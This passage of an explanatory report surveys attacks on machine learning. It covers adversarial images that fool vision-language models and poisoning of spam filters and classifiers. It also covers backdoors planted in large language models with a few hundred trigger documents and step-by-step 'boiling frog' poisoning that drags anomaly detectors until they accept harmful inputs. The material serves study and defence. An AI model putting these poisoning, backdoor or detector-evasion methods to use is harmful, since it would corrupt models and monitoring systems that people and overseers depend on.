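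Current models are still vulnerable, though to very different degrees. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (August 2026) tests an attack on models that answer questions about images. The attack changes an image to try to make the model describe a different, randomly chosen one. The paper reports success rates above 45% against Granite-Vision-3.2-2B when larger changes were allowed, but only about 2% against Phi-3.5-Vision at every size of change. In one example, a model shown a picture of a tank answered "an ambulance".

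Large commercial models also make such errors. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows the ordinary browser versions of models from the GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 series describing an altered picture of a panda as a dog. These are selected examples, so they do not show how often the attack works. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) includes similar examples for GPT-5, Claude 4.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and reports a test of whether people notice the changes. Participants judged only about 32% of the images from the paper's strongest attack to be altered. OpenAI's o3 model zoomed in on one image and flagged the centre as uncertain, but its final answer was still close to the attacker's target.

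The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) lists a 2023 attack that succeeded 22% of the time against Google's Bard and 45% against GPT-4V, but the later papers used different tests, so it is hard to tell whether models have become more robust since then. According to *T-VSS*, training on adversarial examples does help, but it requires generating many such examples and retraining a large model on them.

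The robbery forecaster leaves an attacker much less room because it has only two inputs. A forecaster with hundreds of inputs for every street would be more exposed in principle, but the attacker could not set inputs such as the weather or the distance to the nearest liquor store the way she can set every pixel of an image she uploads.

### Offenders who avoid the forecast

Offenders can also commit their crimes where the forecast is low, without tampering with the inputs. By the standard suggested earlier, a burglar who merely avoids patrols is not attacking the forecaster. In *Robust Spatial-Temporal Incident Prediction*, Mukhopadhyay, Wang and colleagues (2020) still call him an attacker, and ask how to make forecasts that stay accurate when he moves his crimes elsewhere.

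They divide an area into cells. An ordinary forecaster chooses the parameters θ under which the recorded incidents were most likely:

max over θ of Σ f(xᵢ; θ, w)

Here xᵢ is an observation, such as the number of burglaries in a cell on a given day, w stands for features such as the weather and past incidents, and f is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to xᵢ. In the model of Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, the forecaster commits to θ first. The offenders observe it, and each then either stays or shifts his incident to a neighbouring cell, so as to make what happens as unlikely as possible according to the forecast. The forecaster should therefore solve

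max over θ of min over s in S of Σ f(xᵢ(s); θ, w)

where s is one combination of shifts and S contains all the permitted ones. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits and a follower responds. The restriction to neighbouring cells comes from criminology, which suggests that opportunities for similar crimes lie close together and that offenders dislike going far.

An invented example shows what the objective does. Cell A had eight burglaries and neighbouring cell B had two. The forecast is the share of burglaries expected in each cell. The table gives the negative log-likelihood, where lower is better.

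| Forecast for A and B | Nobody moves | All ten burglaries happen in B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 5.0 | 16.1 |
| 50% and 50% | 6.9 | 6.9 |

The ordinary fit is an 80/20 split, which is best if nobody changes their behavior but terrible if everyone avoids A. The max-min solution is an even split, which is less accurate in the ordinary case but much better in the worst case.

Real areas have too many combinations of shifts to check them all, so the paper offers two algorithms. RSALA starts with the ordinary fit and works out the offenders' best response to it. It then refits the model to do as well as possible against the worst response found so far, and repeats both steps until new responses make almost no difference. This reaches the optimum but is slow. AdGrad shifts the incidents, moves the parameters one small step towards fitting the shifted data, and repeats. It is faster but is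 not guaranteed to reach the optimum. Both algorithms assume that offenders react only to what has already happened. Both run before the model goes into use, so the model can still stay fixed after that.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tested the algorithms on 18,255 patrol reports from Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda, 2,602 of them with signs of poaching, and on 2,184 burglaries over seven months of 2014 in a metropolitan area in Tennessee. They then shifted incidents in the test data according to their own model of offenders. Both algorithms had a better likelihood than the ordinary models in every comparison, and RSALA did best. The paper shows the gains only in a bar chart, without the underlying numbers. The test also favours the robust models, because they were prepared for exactly this kind of shift. The experiment does not test whether real poachers and burglars move in this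 way.

The robustness has a drawback when offenders don't move. In the cells with the most burglaries, RSALA predicted about 0.04 fewer incidents per hour than the ordinary model. This difference, which the researchers describe as small, amounts to almost one burglary a day per cell, in an area that had only about ten a day in total. When the researchers let offenders move further, the model eventually predicted a high risk of crime nearly everywhere, which is of little use for deciding where to patrol.

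A department could instead keep its sharper forecast and make its patrols less predictable. *Patrol Security Game* (Yang, Weng and colleagues, 2024) models an attacker who chooses when, where and for how long to strike. Making the patrol schedule more random lowered the attacker's expected payoff when the penalty was high. A fixed rule can still produce unpredictable patrols if it generates the schedule at random.

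### Past the model, but no further

All of these attackers get past a rule or model without changing it. Five deposits of $9,000 leave the limit at $10,000. Displaced burglaries change a frozen formula's inputs but not its parameters. A spammer can share her list of good words with every other spammer, but each of them has to put the words into every message, and the filter still blocks the same spam without them. To get plain spam delivered, or a rival's ordinary email blocked, she would have to change the filter's weights, and no email she sends can change the weights of a frozen filter.

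## How does poisoned training data change what a model learns?

A spam filter that is trained only once gets its weights from a fixed collection of old messages. Anyone who can add messages to that collection before training can influence every decision the filter makes afterwards. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) points out that poisoning also works on models that keep updating, but a model trained once is the simpler case.

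### A poisoned word score

Suppose a company trains a filter on 1,000 good messages and 1,000 spam messages. The word "invoice" occurs in 10 of the good messages and 1 of the spam messages, which are shares of 0.01 and 0.001. The filter's spam score for the word is the share in spam divided by the sum of the two shares:

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.01) ≈ 0.09

Scores run from 0 to 1, so "invoice" counts as a sign of good mail. Now suppose that an attacker sent the company 50 junk messages containing the word before the training, and that an employee correctly marked all of them as spam. The word then occurs in 51 of 1,050 spam messages, a share of about 0.049, and the score becomes

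0.049 / (0.049 + 0.01) ≈ 0.83

Checking the labels would not have protected the company, because every label in the collection is correct. The scoring rule treats every word in a spam message as evidence of spam, so an attacker who cannot set any labels can still poison the filter.

This is the formula behind SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads by 2008. To score a message, SpamBayes combines the scores of up to 150 words, choosing those furthest from the neutral 0.5. By default, it labels a message good if the score is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" in between. If "invoice" is the only informative word in a message, the message gets that word's score, so the 50 junk messages move it from good to unsure. If the attacker has poisoned a second word in the same way, a message with both words scores about 0.91 and is labeled spam.

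### 101 emails among 10,000

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, tested such attacks on SpamBayes. They drew training sets of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public collection of 92,189 emails based on the mail of the energy company Enron, with spam added. They then added attack messages and measured how the filter classified good mail that it had not seen in training. The attacker could write the body of an email but not its header, and all the attack messages were labeled as spam in the training set.

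In the dictionary attack, the attacker knows nothing about the victim's mail except its language. Each of her messages contains an entire English dictionary of 98,568 words. A version with the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups, worked better because it included slang and common misspellings. With 101 of these messages in the training set, about 1% of the total, the SpamBayes filter misclassified 36% of good mail. The researchers judged that most users would then no longer benefit from the filter.

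The 1% figure understates how much of the training text the attacker wrote. Nelson and colleagues calculate that 204 of the Usenet messages contain about 6.4 times as many words as the whole original collection. At that rate, 101 of them contain about 3.2 times as many, so the attacker wrote roughly three quarters of the text that the filter learned from. The messages were so long that a defender who looked at message length would have noticed them.

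Nelson and colleagues also tried to block one particular message, such as a rival's bid for a contract. The attacker fills her spam with words she expects in the bid, such as the names of the rival's products and employees. The researchers picked 20 target messages and added 300 attack messages to an inbox of 5,000, which is 6% (the paper gives 16%, apparently by mistake). An attacker who guessed only 30% of a target's words changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets. The filter also became less likely to associate the words she failed to guess with spam, because the attack messages did not contain them, but this effect was much weaker.

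### The attacker's problem

To poison a model well, an attacker has to work out what the model will learn from her data. This gives her two optimisation problems, one inside the other:

max over P of Σ ℓ(f_P(x), y), summed over V

f_P = argmin over f in F of Σ ℓ(f(x), y), summed over D and P

Here D is the clean training data, P is the poison, and V is a set of examples that the attacker wants the model to get wrong. The second line describes ordinary training. The first line describes the attacker's choice of poison, and to evaluate any choice she must solve the second line for it.

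For the invented search index, she can do this by hand. Suppose the department fits its formula once, on the ten clean weeks and one week in which the attacker raised the index to z while there were 100 crimes. Training then gives

slope = 500 / (1000 + (10/11)(z − 40)²)

An attacker who wants a flat slope should therefore push z as far from 40 as she can. As before, 3,000 false searches in one week cut the slope to 0.275. Spreading them evenly over three weeks cuts it only to about 0.41, though an analyst is more likely to notice the single extreme week.

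The best attack on SpamBayes is also easy to find. Adding a word to an attack message does not change the scores of other words, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message, so adding words never hurts the attack. An attacker who knows nothing about the target message should therefore include every possible word, and one who knows the message should include all the words in it.

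Most models have no such shortcut. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) solved the nested problem step by step for a classifier that separates two classes with as wide a margin as possible. They trained their classifiers on 100 images to tell two handwritten digits apart, such as 7s and 1s. The attack starts with a copy of a 7 labelled as a 1. The attacker retrains the classifier with this image included, calculates which small change to its pixels would most increase the loss on 500 other images, and makes that change. She repeats these steps until another change would barely increase the loss. By then the bottom of the 7 has straightened and the image looks more like a 1.

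In the runs that Biggio and colleagues show, this single image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. A mislabelled digit without the adjustments did much less damage. But one image in about a hundred is a sizeable share, and the attacker knew all the training data, an assumption the researchers call generally unrealistic. They suggest that a real attacker could use similar data from the same source instead. The attack also requires retraining the model at every step, which is quick with 100 images but would require some approximation for a model that takes weeks to train.

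### How much corruption can any model withstand?

A better learning algorithm might resist these attacks, but there is a limit to what any algorithm can guarantee. For example, a spam filter might learn from a pile of good messages and a pile of spam, each containing 1,000 genuine messages and 100 that an attacker planted. The following two situations are both possible.

| | Genuine good mail | Planted in the good pile | Genuine spam | Planted in the spam pile |
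|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situation A | 900 "lunch", 100 "invoice" | 100 "refund" | 900 "pills", 100 "refund" | 100 "invoice" |
| Situation B | 900 "lunch", 100 "refund" | 100 "invoice" | 900 "pills", 100 "invoice" | 100 "refund" |

In both situations, the good pile contains 900 "lunch", 100 "invoice" and 100 "refund" messages, and the spam pile is also the same. Messages about invoices are good in situation A and spam in situation B, but nobody can tell from the data which situation is real. However the filter classifies these messages, it will be wrong in one of the two situations, misclassifying 10% of the genuine good mail or 10% of the genuine spam. Collecting more messages in the same proportions does not help.

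The attacker needed 100 of 1,100 messages in each pile, or about 9.1%. Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved the general result with this kind of argument. No algorithm can guarantee an error below ε once the corrupted share reaches

ε / (1 + ε)

For an error of 5%, the limit is about 4.8% corruption, and for 1% it is about 0.99%. More data or computing time does not raise these limits. A filter that tosses a coin for each doubtful message can do slightly better, because it gets only about half of them wrong in either situation. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* describes such an algorithm, which tolerates a little more corruption than the formula allows.

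Kearns and Li's attacker cannot choose which genuine examples to replace with her own. *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* (1999) proves that if she can, no algorithm can get the error below twice the share of corrupted examples. Random mistakes in the labels are far less harmful. According to *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025), many algorithms can be made as accurate as desired even if such mistakes affect almost half of the labels.

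The bound describes the best possible algorithm in the worst possible situation, so a real attack can do more or less damage. SpamBayes did far worse than the bound requires. Kearns and Li also show that if one of a finite set of candidate rules is exactly right and there is enough data, choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest training examples keeps the error below ε as long as the corrupted share is below ε/4. With 1% corruption, this method could keep the error to just above 4%, though finding the best rule might take impractically long. Real email follows no exact rule, so the comparison with SpamBayes's 36% is loose, but much of the damage probably came from the way SpamBayes scores words. An attacker who controls 10% of the data but knows little about the model, however, may do little harm.

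### General damage, targeted errors and backdoors

In the nested problem, the attacker's goal determines what goes into V. For general damage, V is a sample of ordinary inputs, as in the dictionary attack. The victim is likely to notice because the model makes more errors on ordinary inputs. For a targeted error, V can be a single input, such as the rival's bid. Tests on other mail may then look normal, but the attacker has to know roughly what the input will be.

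For a backdoor, V contains many inputs with the trigger, on which the attacker wants her chosen response, and many without it, on which the model should behave as usual. Ordinary tests can easily miss the backdoor because they do not include the trigger. The attacker does not have to guess a future input, because she can add the trigger to any input she likes. But she needs access to the training data and later to the input. The burglar who wanted one district to look quiet on a particular Friday would have to get the trigger into that week's data.

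### Does the share or the number matter?

The "invoice" example suggests that more clean data would dilute the poison. With ten times as many genuine messages in the same proportions, the attacker's 50 messages would raise the word's score to about 0.37 instead of 0.83.

For a word that nobody else uses, the result is different. SpamBayes pulls the scores of rare words towards a neutral value:

score = (s × x + N × p) / (s + N)

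Here p is the score from the first formula, N is the number of training messages that contain the word, x is the neutral value and s is its weight. Suppose x is 0.5, s is 1, and the attacker puts the invented word "zorvex" into ten spam messages. No good message contains it, so p is 1 and the score is 10.5/11, or about 0.95. The score is the same whether the collection has two thousand other messages or two million, because none of them contain "zorvex". Clean messages do dilute the poison for "invoice", since some of them contain that word.

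Something similar seems to happen in large language models, which learn to produce text from huge collections of documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 such models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per parameter, so larger models trained on more text, and they also trained some of the smaller models on half or double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training text. Each poisoned document consisted of the opening of an ordinary document, a fixed trigger phrase and a few hundred random tokens. A model with the backdoor should write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

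One hundred poisoned documents were not enough for the attack to succeed, but 250 were enough for models of every size. The researchers judged success by the rise in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, and considered a rise of 50 enough to make the text noticeably worse. With 250 or 500 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest, so the share fell more than twentyfold without weakening the attack.

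Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models, which means training them further on a smaller dataset. They used OpenAI's public service to train GPT-3.5-turbo to answer in German after a trigger. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. However, the number required also depended on the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the parameters. With a dataset of 1,000 examples, it varied from 20 to 90 as the learning rate changed.

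The researchers tested only a few simple backdoors and trained no model from scratch with more than 13 billion parameters. They leave open whether a more complicated behaviour, such as a harmful action in a particular context, would need more documents. They also did not test whether the backdoors survive realistic versions of the further training developers use to make a model helpful and safe, and they call earlier evidence on this inconclusive. In a small simulation, they trained models that switched to German after a trigger to answer German questions in English. One hundred such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo, and the same kind of training brought it close to zero in a smaller model. This is encouraging, but the training directly targeted the backdoor's behaviour, and a developer who does not know what the backdoor does might target the wrong behaviour.

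### Later tests and a challenge

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) partly confirms the result for a different attack, which makes a model reveal its owner's fine-tuning data. With 100 poisoned examples, one model reproduced 6.5% to 7.5% of the data almost word for word, and another about 6%, as the dataset grew from 2,500 to 10,000 examples. This fourfold increase is a much weaker test than the ones by Souly and colleagues.

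In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that clean data can strengthen a backdoor. They told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction. With these lists added, the copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training for longer on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

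The researchers' explanation is that Michael's name appeared in every poisoned example, so nothing showed that the name mattered. The clean examples had the same task without the name, so the model could connect the German with Michael. An image classifier behaved similarly. It was trained on 500 digits with a white patch in the corner and the wrong label 7, along with correctly labelled examples of other digits. It mistook 9.8% of those other digits for a 7 when they had a patch. This rose to 60.5% after the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled digits without a patch.

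The attacker still needs enough poisoned examples. In another experiment, a model trained on 600 archaic bird names mixed with modern ones answered Michael in a 19th-century style 77% of the time, but a model trained on a dataset of the same size with only 100 archaic names did so less than 8% of the time. Clean data are not always necessary, since one model trained only on 100,000 poisoned number lists learned to answer in German 74% of the time. These experiments involved only fine-tuning and a small image classifier. Almost no document in web text contains the trigger, so training from scratch on it already provides plenty of contrast, and the findings fit those of Souly and colleagues. The experiments suggest that testing or filtering a batch of training data in isolation could miss a backdoor.

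### Where the share still matters

A survey, *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), takes the 250-document result to mean that poisoning in general depends on the number of poisoned samples rather than their share. That goes too far, because the result is about backdoors. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted larger shares of the training text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed

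increase ≈ C × (poisoned share)ᵃ

C and a varied with the size of the model and the length of training. If everything in the training process changes smoothly with the share of poisoned data, a should be 2. A small share moves the parameters by a distance proportional to the share. The clean loss is almost flat near its minimum, so it increases only with the square of that distance. Reducing the share to a tenth would therefore reduce the increase in clean loss to a hundredth.

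This argument cannot explain why the measured exponents were not whole numbers. Halder and colleagues offer a simplified model in which rare examples carry much of the useful information. In this model, the exponent a can be well below 1, depending on how rare those examples are and how much data there is. With an exponent of 0.5, one hundredth of the poison would still do one tenth of the damage. But for any positive exponent, a fixed number of bad documents does less general damage as the dataset grows.

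An attacker can sometimes poison a much larger share of the training data than a backdoor needs. According to earlier work cited in the 2026 survey, poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million captioned web images, would cost about $60. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that someone could alter enough of Wikipedia to control about 0.27% of a common training dataset for language models, which is more than a thousand times the share that was enough to backdoor their largest models.

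A crime forecaster could have a backdoor too. Suppose the department adds an input that is 1 if a tip in the previous week mentioned a certain gang and 0 otherwise. Only the attacker ever mentions the gang, and she files ten false robbery reports after each of her tips. An ordinary least-squares fit then gives the input a coefficient of about 10, however many other weeks are on record, and a later tip about the gang raises the forecast by about ten robberies. The original robbery formula has no input that only the attacker triggers, because genuine tips also help to determine c. If the record is long, the LASSO, which the Mexico City researchers used to choose their search terms, would probably drop the gang input because it explains only a few weeks.

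## Why does constant updating make a model easier to poison?

To poison a model that is trained only once, an attacker has to act before the training. A model that keeps learning accepts new data for as long as it is in use, and what it has already learned can affect which data it accepts next. An attacker can therefore move it in small steps to a state that no single batch of data would have produced.

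### Dragging an average

Suppose the police department wants to catch false tips before they reach the robbery forecast. Its analyst writes a detector that keeps a running average of tips per day, currently 20, and accepts any day whose count is within 10 of that average. An officer reviews the other days, which are left out of the average. After each accepted day, the new average gives that day's count a weight of 1/100 and the old average a weight of 99/100.

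An attacker wants to send enough tips on a later day to bring that day's total to 40. She starts by sending just enough to bring today's total to 30, which the detector accepts. The average rises to 20.1, so tomorrow the detector will accept up to 30.1. If she brings the total to the new limit each day, the detector accepts every day's total, and after 100 days the average is 30 and a day with 40 tips passes.

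Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how fast such an attack can go. They studied a simple detector that security researchers have used to find network break-ins. Each data point is a list of numbers, and the detector accepts a point if its distance from the mean of past data is at most r. Each accepted point moves the mean, but r stays fixed. The attacker can add points but cannot change or delete anyone else's, and she always knows where the mean is. She wants the detector to accept a harmful input that is initially too far from the mean.

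Her best move is to put each point at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the target. If the detector keeps all n of its initial points and every point that follows, her first point is one of n + 1 and moves the mean by r/(n + 1). The next moves it by r/(n + 2), and so on. After i attack points the mean has moved by this many radii:

D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

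The steps get smaller because each new point joins a larger crowd. If the detector instead gives every new point the same weight 1/n, as in the example with the tips, the steps stay the same size:

D = i/n

If n = 1,000 and the target requires a displacement of 5 radii, the attacker needs at least 1,000 × (e⁵ − 1) points, or about 147,400, against the detector that keeps every point. She needs 5,000 against the one with constant weights. If the mean is frozen, she would have to use evasion instead, disguising the harmful input.

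Many systems use a training window that drops the oldest point whenever a new one arrives. Kloft and Laskov note that much the same argument applies to these systems. The attack is somewhat faster against them, because the point that leaves the window is usually further behind than the current mean. Calculated step by step, the attack takes about 2,700 points to produce the same displacement of 5 radii.

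### What forgetting is good for

A detector that forgets helps the attacker, but it also helps the department when the normal number of tips changes. Suppose a new app makes it easier to send tips, and the normal daily number rises permanently. The rise is small enough that the detector accepts the new days. (If the number suddenly jumped by more than r, the detector would reject every new day and learn nothing.) The table compares detectors that each start with 1,000 points.

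| How the detector learns | Attack points needed to move the mean by 5 radii | Share of a real shift covered after 1,000 new points |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen mean | No number is enough | 0% |
| Keeps every point | At least 147,400 | 50% |
| Gives each new point a weight of 1/1,000 | 5,000 | 63% |
| Keeps the latest 1,000 points | About 2,700 | 100% |

The detector that keeps every point also adapts more slowly as points accumulate. Once it has seen a million points, another 1,000 move it only 0.1% of the way through a shift in the data. Kloft and Laskov therefore don't find the large number in the second row very reassuring, since the detector loses the ability to adjust, which was the reason for updating it. They suggest a large window as a compromise. A window of 10,000 points makes the attacker send ten times as many points, but the detector also takes ten times as long to follow a real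 change.

Suppose honest data drift steadily by one radius every 10,000 points, and the department wants the mean to lag by no more than a tenth of a radius. Under the same update rule with constant weights, the lag is n/10,000 radii, so n can be at most 1,000. An attacker who supplies all the data can then move the mean by one radius every 1,000 points, ten times as fast as the drift the detector was designed to follow. Halving the lag would let her move the mean twice as fast.

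### When honest data push back

So far the attacker has supplied every point after the attack began. Usually honest data keep arriving as well, and they pull the mean back. Suppose a share ν of new points comes from the attacker and the rest are honest, with constant weights of 1/n. An attack point moves the mean forward by 1/n radii. An honest point moves it back by D/n on average, because honest points still centre on the original mean, which is now D radii behind. The two effects balance when

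ν = (1 − ν) × D, so D = ν / (1 − ν)

An attacker who controls 5% of the traffic can expect to move the mean by at most about 0.05 radii, however long she continues. With 20% the limit is 0.25 radii, and with 50% it is a whole radius. Her share of the data determines this limit, and a shorter window gets her to it sooner but doesn't change it.

The result assumes that the detector accepts every honest point, even after the mean has moved. In practice, a detector that has moved far enough begins to reject honest points on the far side. These no longer pull the mean back, and the attack speeds up. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a rule that restores a safe earlier state and stops the updates if the detector rejects more than a share α of honest points. The expected displacement then stays below

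(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

For ν = 5% and α = 0.5%, this is about 0.058, so the limit hardly changes. But to apply the rule, the department has to know which rejected points are legitimate, and it has to start with clean data.

Both limits also describe averages for an attacker whose share of the data stays the same. An attacker who controls 1% of a year's data may control most of the data that arrives in one afternoon. A short window makes this easy to exploit. In the robbery formula, r is the average over four weeks, so one week of false reports makes up a quarter of the data behind r but less than 1% of the two-year training window.

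### Attacks hidden in web requests

Kloft and Laskov tested their analysis on web requests recorded over ten days at a German research institute. The harmful inputs were 20 known exploits, which make a vulnerable program run an attacker's code. The detector started with 250 normal requests, and its radius was wide enough to accept 99.9% of normal traffic. Each update replaced the stored point closest to the new one. In simulations, the attack progressed at a steady rate against this rule, and faster when the data had many dimensions, even though the rule keeps the stored points varied, which might be expected to make poisoning harder.

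The attacker also had to turn her ideal data points into requests that a web server would accept without an error. She did this by joining pieces of normal requests and hiding them in a part of the request that servers ignore. Because the results only approximated the ideal points, the attack progressed about half as fast as constant weights would have allowed.

The attacker still succeeded with all 20 exploits. She had to overwrite between 2% and 35% of the 250 initial points, or 5 to about 88 requests, according to the journal version of the paper (Kloft and Laskov, 2012). The 2010 version gives 0 to 35%. The recording contains about 14,500 requests a day, so 250 points cover less than half an hour of traffic. A real detector would probably have a longer memory. The attacker also supplied all the new data in this test.

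With a training set of 1,000 requests, the exploits lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the accepted region. At such short distances, keeping every point gives almost no extra protection. The furthest exploit would take 179 attack points against constant weights and 196 against a detector that never forgets. The difference between 5,000 and 147,400 points applies to a target 5 radii away.

A limit on the attacker's share of the traffic would have helped more. Kloft and Laskov calculate that an attacker would need to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of it, depending on the exploit. For the exploit that required the largest share, a simulated attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%, so their formula predicted the limit well. Supplying 15% of a busy website's traffic would be expensive, but a small organisation that receives a few hundred tips a month has much less honest data to protect it.

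### Raising the noise week by week

The same step-by-step attack also works on detectors that retrain from scratch. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) attacked a detector that looks for unusual amounts of traffic on a large network, in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*. The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few patterns that account for most of the variation in normal traffic. It raises an alarm if too much of the current traffic does not fit these patterns.

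The attacker plans to flood a victim with traffic along one route through the network. In the week before the flood, she sends meaningless extra traffic, called chaff, along that route. She adds more when the route is already busy, which makes its traffic vary more. The retrained detector treats large swings on this route as normal. Without poisoning, the detector missed 4% of floods on data from Abilene, an American research network. Adding 4% more traffic to the route doubled that rate, and adding 10% raised it to 24%.

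An attacker with more time can start with a small amount of chaff and increase it gradually. Rubinstein and colleagues call this a "Boiling Frog" attack, after the folk tale about a frog that doesn't notice the water getting hotter. Increasing the traffic by 5% a week over three weeks gave the attacker a 50% chance of evading the detector.

*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) explains why retraining does not remove the effect of poisoned data. At the end of each week, the operator removes everything the current detector flagged and trains the next detector on the rest. The attacker's added traffic, called chaff, is too weak in the first week to be flagged, so it stays in the training data. The next detector tolerates a little more, which lets stronger chaff into the following week's data. Each detector trains on only one week of data, so the early chaff is soon gone, but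 its effect remains because it influenced which data the later detectors were trained on.

How much an attacker can do in a single week depends on what she knows. In the 2009 experiments, an attacker who knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, raised the miss rate to 38% by adding 10% more traffic. Rubinstein and colleagues consider such knowledge unrealistic and use this attacker mainly to measure the worst-case damage. They also think the 30% of extra traffic needed for a miss rate of about 90% would probably attract attention, which is one reason to spread an attack over several weeks.

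The researchers tested the gradual attack on simulated weeks because the six months of real data changed too much for the detector to work consistently from one week to the next. Normal traffic in the simulation followed the same pattern every week, which should make anomalies easier to detect, so they regard success there as strong evidence of a weakness. It is less clear how the attack would fare on a real network, where large natural changes in traffic could hide the chaff or undo its effect.

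Gradual poisoning may also work less well on other models. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) examines neural networks that learn online to detect attacks on industrial control systems, and its title describes them as robust.

### Watching the model and reacting

The attackers above follow a plan they could write in advance. An attacker who can see how the model is changing can also adjust each step based on the effect of the last one. The best timing depends on when she needs the model to be wrong.

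*Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (2018) distinguishes two cases, which the survey *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019) explains. In the semi-online case, the attacker cares only about the model at the end of the stream. For example, a burglar may need the police forecast to be wrong only on one particular Friday. In the fully online case, the model makes predictions throughout the stream, and the attacker wants errors throughout, as when an opponent of the police forecasts tries to discredit them every week.

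Suppose the burglar can supply 100 points to the detector with weights of 1/1,000. If she sends them in a row just before Friday, the mean moves by 0.1 radii. If she sends them earlier and 1,000 honest points follow, only about 0.037 radii of that shift remain by Friday. The political opponent cannot wait until the end, so she has to keep adding poisoned points to replace the shift that honest points undo. In the experiments in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, attacks that took the order of the data into account did significantly better than one that ignored it.

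The attacker does not need to know what data will come next. *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) considers someone who can alter each item as it arrives but knows neither the later items nor the distribution they come from. It treats the attack as a control problem, in which the attacker uses poisoned items to steer the model while the honest data change unpredictably. In one method, model predictive control, the attacker plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first, and then plans again from the updated model. Another method uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Both produced nearly optimal attacks in the experiments, and the paper also proves a limit on how much the attacker loses by not knowing the distribution.

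This attacker can also alter items that other people send, which gives her more control than someone who can only add tips to the police department's file. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) compares four standard defences and finds that, under realistic conditions, the attacker's success depends on how easy the learning problem is. For example, if quiet and busy districts differed greatly in every input in the honest data, a few plausible-looking false weeks would probably not make a model confuse them.

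### Models that adjust to the inputs they classify

Some models learn from the inputs they classify. In test-time adaptation, a developer trains a model in the usual way and then lets it adjust to unlabelled data during use. For example, an image classifier trained on clear photographs could adjust to fog without anyone labelling foggy ones. Some methods change the model's parameters to make its predictions more confident. Others use the latest batch of inputs to recalculate the averages by which the model scales its internal values.

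One input can then change the answer for another. Suppose a model puts an image in class A if a certain value is above the average of its batch. Nine legitimate images have the values 1 to 9, and a tenth has the value 5. The average is 5, so the image with the value 7 is in class A. If an attacker supplies the tenth image and gives it the value 35, the average rises to 8 and the image with the value 7 drops out of class A, even though the attacker did not change that image and may never have seen it.

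*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) showed that manipulating a small set of inputs can change a model's predictions for other, harmless ones. With a frozen model, an attacker has to alter the input whose prediction she wants to change. In the example, the effect ends with the batch, because the model calculates a new average for the next one. If the model also updates its parameters, the effect can last longer.

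*On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) questions how much an attacker could do in practice. It argues that earlier studies often gave her too much access to the model's current parameters, which are hard to know because they change constantly. It also counts every input she submits towards her attack budget, including harmless ones sent only to see how the model responds. An attack that uses ten poisoned images but needs a thousand queries to design them would therefore count as 1,010 inputs.

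Earlier attacks were also easy to notice, because they caused errors in general or across a whole class of inputs. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) proposes an attack that changes the model's answers only for inputs with a chosen trigger and aims to leave its other answers unchanged. This is a backdoor, but the attacker installs it entirely while the model is in use. Because the model learns from the same stream of inputs it answers, the attacker needs only one kind of access. Causing the wrong answers can conflict with staying hidden, and the attack prioritizes the wrong answers.

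### Frequency and memory

These attacks all exploit updating, but "constant updating" combines several choices that a department could make separately. A model can update often and still have a long memory, for example. The next table uses the earlier detector, which starts with 1,000 points, and again gives the number of attack points needed to move its mean by 5 radii if the attacker supplies all new data.

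| What the detector remembers | Updated after every point | Updated after every 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| Every point | About 147,000 | About 226,000 |
| The latest 1,000 points | About 2,700 | 5,000 |

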